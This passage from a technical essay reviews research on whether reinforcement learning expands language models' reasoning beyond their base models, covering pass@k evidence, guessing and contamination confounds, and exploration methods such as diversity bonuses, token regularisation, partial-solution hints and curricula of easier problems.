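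Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, report more mixed results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained overall, 39 were outside mathematics. The base model had already learned a lot of mathematics from a stronger model, which may have left less to discover there.

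The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that had only been pretrained, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics. If the model was first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more consistent.

Studies of agents that act in several steps have also produced results that differ from those of Yue and colleagues. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent scored 33.5% with one attempt on one category of tasks, slightly below its base model's 36.3%. With 64 attempts it was four points ahead, and its lead had been growing with the number of attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent from GLM 4.5 Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters. On a search task, the agent scored higher with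 two attempts than the base model did with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the base model would have caught up. The widening gap in the first study is harder to explain as a gain in reliability alone, since that would help most when attempts are few.

### New skills from old ones

Nobody knows exactly what was in an ordinary language model's pretraining data, so a solution that looks new may already have been in that data. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing tasks. Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills in ways its base model did not, even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe also controlled the pretraining in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).

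They pretrained a small model from scratch on a language of symbols, in which each step applied one rule, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then gave it long strings to reduce to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The model received a reward of 1 if it reached the right final symbol and formatted its steps correctly, whether or not the steps followed the rules. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the token limit.

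With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only the three easier levels. It had learned to combine steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of applying the two rules above in succession. Such shortcuts were not in the pretraining data, and the researchers could check every one against the rules.

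The model could learn this because it earned rewards on easier problems while it was still finding the shortcuts. The shortcuts started to become common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps only after about 12,500. A shorter run would have suggested that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does. The researchers also repeatedly trained another copy to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it copied invalid steps that appeared in those attempts. GRPO avoided many of these steps because it also learned from failures, where they were more common.

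The token limit affects this result too. The base model knew all the individual rules, and with more tokens it might have solved the hard problems slowly. Training gave it a shorter method. Shan Yang's analysis could partly count that gain as finishing, but the model had never seen the method before. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 before, and it applied them to new variables.

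### Lucky guesses and other confounds

Pass@k also gives credit for correct guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, with the reasoning judged by another language model. By this measure, a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model on AIME problems at every $k$ they tried.

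Guessing probably does not explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues looked at the grade-school problems that each 7B model solved less than 5% of the time, and read the responses that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but these are too few problems to settle the matter. Programming is a better check because it is hard to write a program that passes many tests by luck, and they found crossings there too.

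Test problems may also have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The base model could then recall a solution after enough attempts, and reinforcement learning would seem to add less than it does. Removing problems that were in the reinforcement learning data, as Chen Yang did for DeepScaleR, does not solve this. Shan Yang's tests included 276 recent competition problems, some of which were published after all the models were released. Reach was still at most 2.1 points, so contamination is unlikely to explain why it was so small.

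No finite number of attempts can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. After 1,024 failures, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Chen Yang points out that success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts, although the chances of at least one success in 4,096 attempts are 98% and 4%. A base model "could" always have produced a given answer, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. But for someone who can make only ten attempts, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two is in practice the same as adding a new ability.

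Most of these measurements come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none come from the strongest systems of late 2026. Those systems have found new things. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, and the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its library Mathlib certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof rules out any general claim that trained models find nothing new, but it does not show how much reinforcement learning, search or pretraining contributed.

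## Experiments that add exploration to training

The measurements in the last section show that training can make some correct answers rarer, but they don't explain why. If a model stops improving on a problem because it never samples a good answer, making it try more varied answers or showing it part of a good one should help, especially on problems it rarely solves. Training experiments can test this directly, much as Harrison and colleagues tested their corrections by moving simulated sellers away from the uninformative price.

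Some of these interventions only change how training treats answers the model already samples, for example by rewarding the rare ones more. Others add new information, such as the beginning of a human solution. When the success rate is close to zero, theory predicts that only new information will help. A larger reward for correct answers has no effect if the model never produces one, and the lower bounds of Foster and colleagues imply that even a well-designed algorithm must usually generate a rare answer before learning it. But a model that is given the first half of a solution only has to find the second half.

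### Rewarding unusual answers

Tuyls and colleagues gave a language model a small bonus for answers that differ from the others in the same GRPO group. They measured the difference in the base model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. For each answer $i$, they average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and compress the result to a shorter list $h_i$. The bonus is

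$$\beta\, h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_j h_j^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all the answers in the group, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a constant and $\beta$ is 0.01. An answer earns more if few others point in the same direction. Suppose seven of eight answers point one way and the eighth is at right angles to them, all with length 1. With $\lambda=1$, and before multiplying by $\beta$, the eighth answer gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/8.

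They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with three runs per method. Plain GRPO beat the base model at small $k$ but fell behind it at large $k$, as in the earlier studies. With the bonus, the model roughly matched or beat the base model at large $k$ and lost a little performance at small $k$. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did in 256.

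Tuyls and colleagues switched the bonus off for groups in which every answer is wrong, after finding that it made performance worse. In its final form, the method therefore gives no help on a problem until the model has solved it at least once. In principle, the bonus could help in all-wrong groups too, because it would still favour unusual answers. GRPO's scaling may be part of the reason it didn't. GRPO divides the differences between rewards in a group by their standard deviation. A bonus of at most 0.01 hardly matters when a group has both right and wrong answers. But when every answer is wrong, the bonuses are the only differences, and the division makes them as large as the usual differences between right and wrong answers, so the model learns to give unusual wrong answers.

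He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, gave extra reward only to unusual answers that were also correct. Their model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, wrote 32 proofs of each theorem for the proof checker Lean. They ranked the proofs by the model's own probability, from 0 for the most probable to 31 for the least. A correct proof with rank $k$ earned

$$1-0.25\cdot\frac{32-k}{32},$$

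which is 0.75 for the most probable proof and 0.99 for the least. Wrong proofs earned nothing.

They argue for this reward by considering a typical update, which might multiply the chance of a correct proof by 1.2. If the model already succeeds half the time, pass@512 is almost 100% and can barely rise. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, but if it succeeds once in a million attempts, the rise is only from 0.05% to 0.06%. Improving pass@512 therefore depends on proofs with a probability of around one in 512, and He and colleagues found that plain GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely. With the new reward, pass@$k$ improved substantially at large $k$, up to the limit of 512, and fell slightly at $k=1$ and $k=2$. In a larger run, the trained model proved 88.8% of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the base model.

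A reward can also apply to a whole set of answers. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) multiply a set's average reward by a measure of how many different strategies it contains, as judged by another language model. A wrong answer can then gain probability if it adds a new strategy to a set that also contains correct answers. But if every answer is wrong, the product is zero however many strategies the set contains. Orney, Hamid and colleagues report improvements in pass@$k$ of up to 20% on mathematics tests.

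Outside mathematics, one such bonus did not help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* gave a search agent an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent solved four problems that its base model did not and failed three that the base model solved, a smaller net gain than ordinary reinforcement learning produced. The base model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so a lack of variety probably did not limit the agent.

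### Protecting the alternatives

Training can also reduce a model's exploration by suppressing individual tokens. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When an answer containing such a word is wrong, GRPO makes the word less likely, and after many updates the model seldom uses it when uncertain.

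Their method, Lp-Reg, adds a penalty to keep such tokens from disappearing. At each position it drops every token whose probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the probabilities are 90% for "so", 6% for "then", 3% for "wait" and 1% for "cost". The cut-off is 1.8%, so the method drops "cost" as noise and keeps "wait" at just over 3%. The penalty is the KL divergence from this filtered distribution to the model's own, which grows without limit as the model's probability for a retained token approaches zero. The penalty applies only if the sampled token survived the filter, was among the least probable 1% or so in the batch, and came from an answer that scored below average.

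On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% accuracy with Lp-Reg, compared with 57.4% with plain GRPO. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 52.5% and 48.6%. A general entropy bonus did much worse than plain GRPO, at 50.4% and 23.3% respectively, and Lp-Reg collapsed without its noise filter. These results suggest that it matters which alternatives a model keeps. However, they are averages for single answers, so they do not show whether the model can solve more problems given hundreds of attempts.

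*EEPO* (2025) changes the sampling. For each question, the model writes four answers. If its recent entropy is below a threshold, the training program takes a temporary copy of the model and applies one update that makes those four answers less likely. The copy then writes four more. GRPO updates the real model on all eight answers, and the program discards the changes to the copy. The temporary update minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of the first four answers, where $p$ is the token's probability. This pushes hardest on tokens the model was nearly sure of, because the slope of this loss is 10 at $p=0.9$ but only 1.1 at $p=0.1$.

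| Base model | Plain GRPO | Best alternative | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 35.9% | 38.3% |

The table gives average accuracy on four or five mathematics tests. The alternatives were a higher sampling temperature, an entropy bonus, looser limits on updates, and more answers per question, each at its best setting. About 70% of the improvement over GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B came from AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems. The paper measured pass@$k$ only for this model on this test, and EEPO's advantage remained with more attempts.

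Unlike the bonuses for correct answers, EEPO can act before the model has had any success. How much it could help depends on how likely the model already is to produce a correct answer. Suppose one wrong approach has 99% of the probability. If the temporary update removed that approach entirely, every other answer would become 100 times as likely. A correct answer's chance would rise from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, but if it started at one in a hundred million, it would reach only one in a million.

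### Other causes of the improvements

Any change to the reward also changes the size and direction of the updates, so an improvement may not come from exploration. In an experiment that shows how large this effect can be, He and colleagues counted how many of 9,600 theorems each version proved in a single pass through the training data.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 7,707 |
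| Plain GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

Training on each batch of proofs twice helped almost as much as the new reward. According to He and colleagues, the first update moves the probabilities of common proofs as far as GRPO allows, which leaves the second to work on the rare ones. If so, rare proofs still matter, but they don't need a reward for being rare. The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model. In a separate run, that penalty alone prevented losses at large $k$ but brought little improvement over the base model.

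Huang, Xu and colleagues found that plain GRPO on the 14B model improved from 51.1% to 57.4% when they replaced eight small updates per batch with a single one. Lp-Reg then added less than half as much. On the 32B model, Lp-Reg helped more, adding 4.0 points compared with 1.3 from the change in updates. Lp-Reg also loosens GRPO's limits on updates, which could account for some of its effect.

Comparisons between methods are also sensitive to tuning. Huang, Xu and colleagues ran the rival methods with their published settings and reported each method's best score at any point in training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. When Tuyls and colleagues compared their bonus with the reward for unlikely proofs, they left out the second update and the stronger penalty that He and colleagues had used. This isolates the effect of the two rewards but does not show which complete method works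 better.

### When the model almost never succeeds

The sharpest test of the theory is on problems where the model has essentially no success to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a puzzle of this kind. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model has to give the path from the centre to a named end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never got it right. Prakash and Buvanesh tried plain reinforcement learning, a method that encourages variety by rewarding at least one success among several attempts, and two methods that score the steps within an answer. With all four, the success rate was still zero at the end of training. All four succeeded on a smaller puzzle, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start.

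The score for a single step measures how much that step improves the chance of finishing correctly, so every step scores zero if no attempt ever finishes correctly. Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models, which could solve 65% or 85% of the puzzles, complete the unfinished answers. This gave at least half of the steps a non-zero score, but the model being trained still failed and often repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models solved the puzzles in ways too different from what the weaker model could do.

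Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, reached a similar result in mathematics. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Neither an entropy bonus nor looser limits on updates made more of these problems solvable than plain GRPO did, and both made the model's choices increasingly random. Training the model directly to maximise pass@$k$ gave worse results, especially for larger $k$. That objective gives some of the reward to wrong answers to encourage variety, which weakens the signal from the few correct ones.

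These failures fit the theory better than they fit the rule that exploration helps most on the hardest problems. Rewards for rare answers helped most at large $k$, on problems the model could occasionally solve, and variety alone did not help on problems it never solved.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues then gave the model the opening of a human solution as a hint for each hard problem. They tried several lengths and chose the shortest that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used an opening of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. They told the model to continue from there and trained it with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model learned only from its own continuations, so it never had to imitate the human text.

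The table gives success rates without hints, on the hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a student competition not used in training.

| Training | Hard, $k=1$ | Hard, $k=16$ | HMMT, $k=1$ | HMMT, $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| GRPO with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |

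Plain GRPO did surprisingly well on problems chosen because the model had failed them 128 times. The untrained model's 0.6% success rate on these problems, shown in the first row, helps explain this. A problem with that success rate produces 128 failures in a row almost half the time, so many of them were very hard but not impossible for the model. The hints added only two points at $k=1$ but ten at $k=16$, which suggests that they mainly helped the model solve new problems. Some of the gain on the training problems could come from remembering their answers, but that would not explain the improvement on HMMT.

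Outside information also has to be in a form the model can use. Imitating the human solutions did harm, probably because people write proofs very differently from the way the model reasons. Qu and colleagues also tested why practice with hints carried over to problems without them. When they told the model not to repeat or mention the hint, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. They conclude that revisiting the hint's ideas normally brings the model close to positions it could reach by itself.

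The partial solutions can also come from the model itself. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, took 1,000 problems that a version of Llama 3.1 8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling from the same model until it had solved each problem once, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and used the openings as hints. Even counting the compute used in the initial search, training was about twice as efficient as the next best method, in which the model imitated the solutions before reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, and at 64 attempts the method led the others by 28 points.

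This method makes much better use of a lucky success without adding outside knowledge. Ordinary training uses a rare correct answer for one update and then discards it, whereas here the model practises from it repeatedly. In the earlier example of an answer with 20 steps, a model that starts from the first 19 correct steps has only the last one to find. Once it has learned that step, it can start from the first 18 and learn step 19, which helps it in much the same way as feedback after every step. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, starting from these partial answers makes the number of attempts needed grow much more slowly with the length of the answer, where it would otherwise grow exponentially. Finding the first correct answer still takes many attempts, as the lower bounds require.

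The model does not always follow the openings it sees. On one problem, more than half of the openings referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used that theorem in about 90% of its answers. During training it gradually switched to an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which it had originally used less than 2% of the time.

### Adding easier problems

Easier problems are another source of reward, but studies disagree about whether they help. Prakash and Buvanesh found that nothing worked on their puzzle except mixing in an equal number of smaller puzzles, each with five branches of five nodes. The model then learned to solve the large puzzle with no change to the algorithm. Qu and colleagues found that adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones reduced the success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%. They attribute this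 to interference, in which training concentrates on problems that already produce rewards and holds back progress on the rest.

The two results are compatible if the effect of easy problems depends on whether they teach a skill that the hard ones need. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried puzzles with only two branches, and the model learned to check two branches and stop. When the branches were very short, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither version helped with the large puzzle. In a small experiment with one hard and one easy problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it down considerably. Hints removed most of the harm. With about 1,000 easy problems included, the model with hints still solved the hard ones on 14.0% of attempts.
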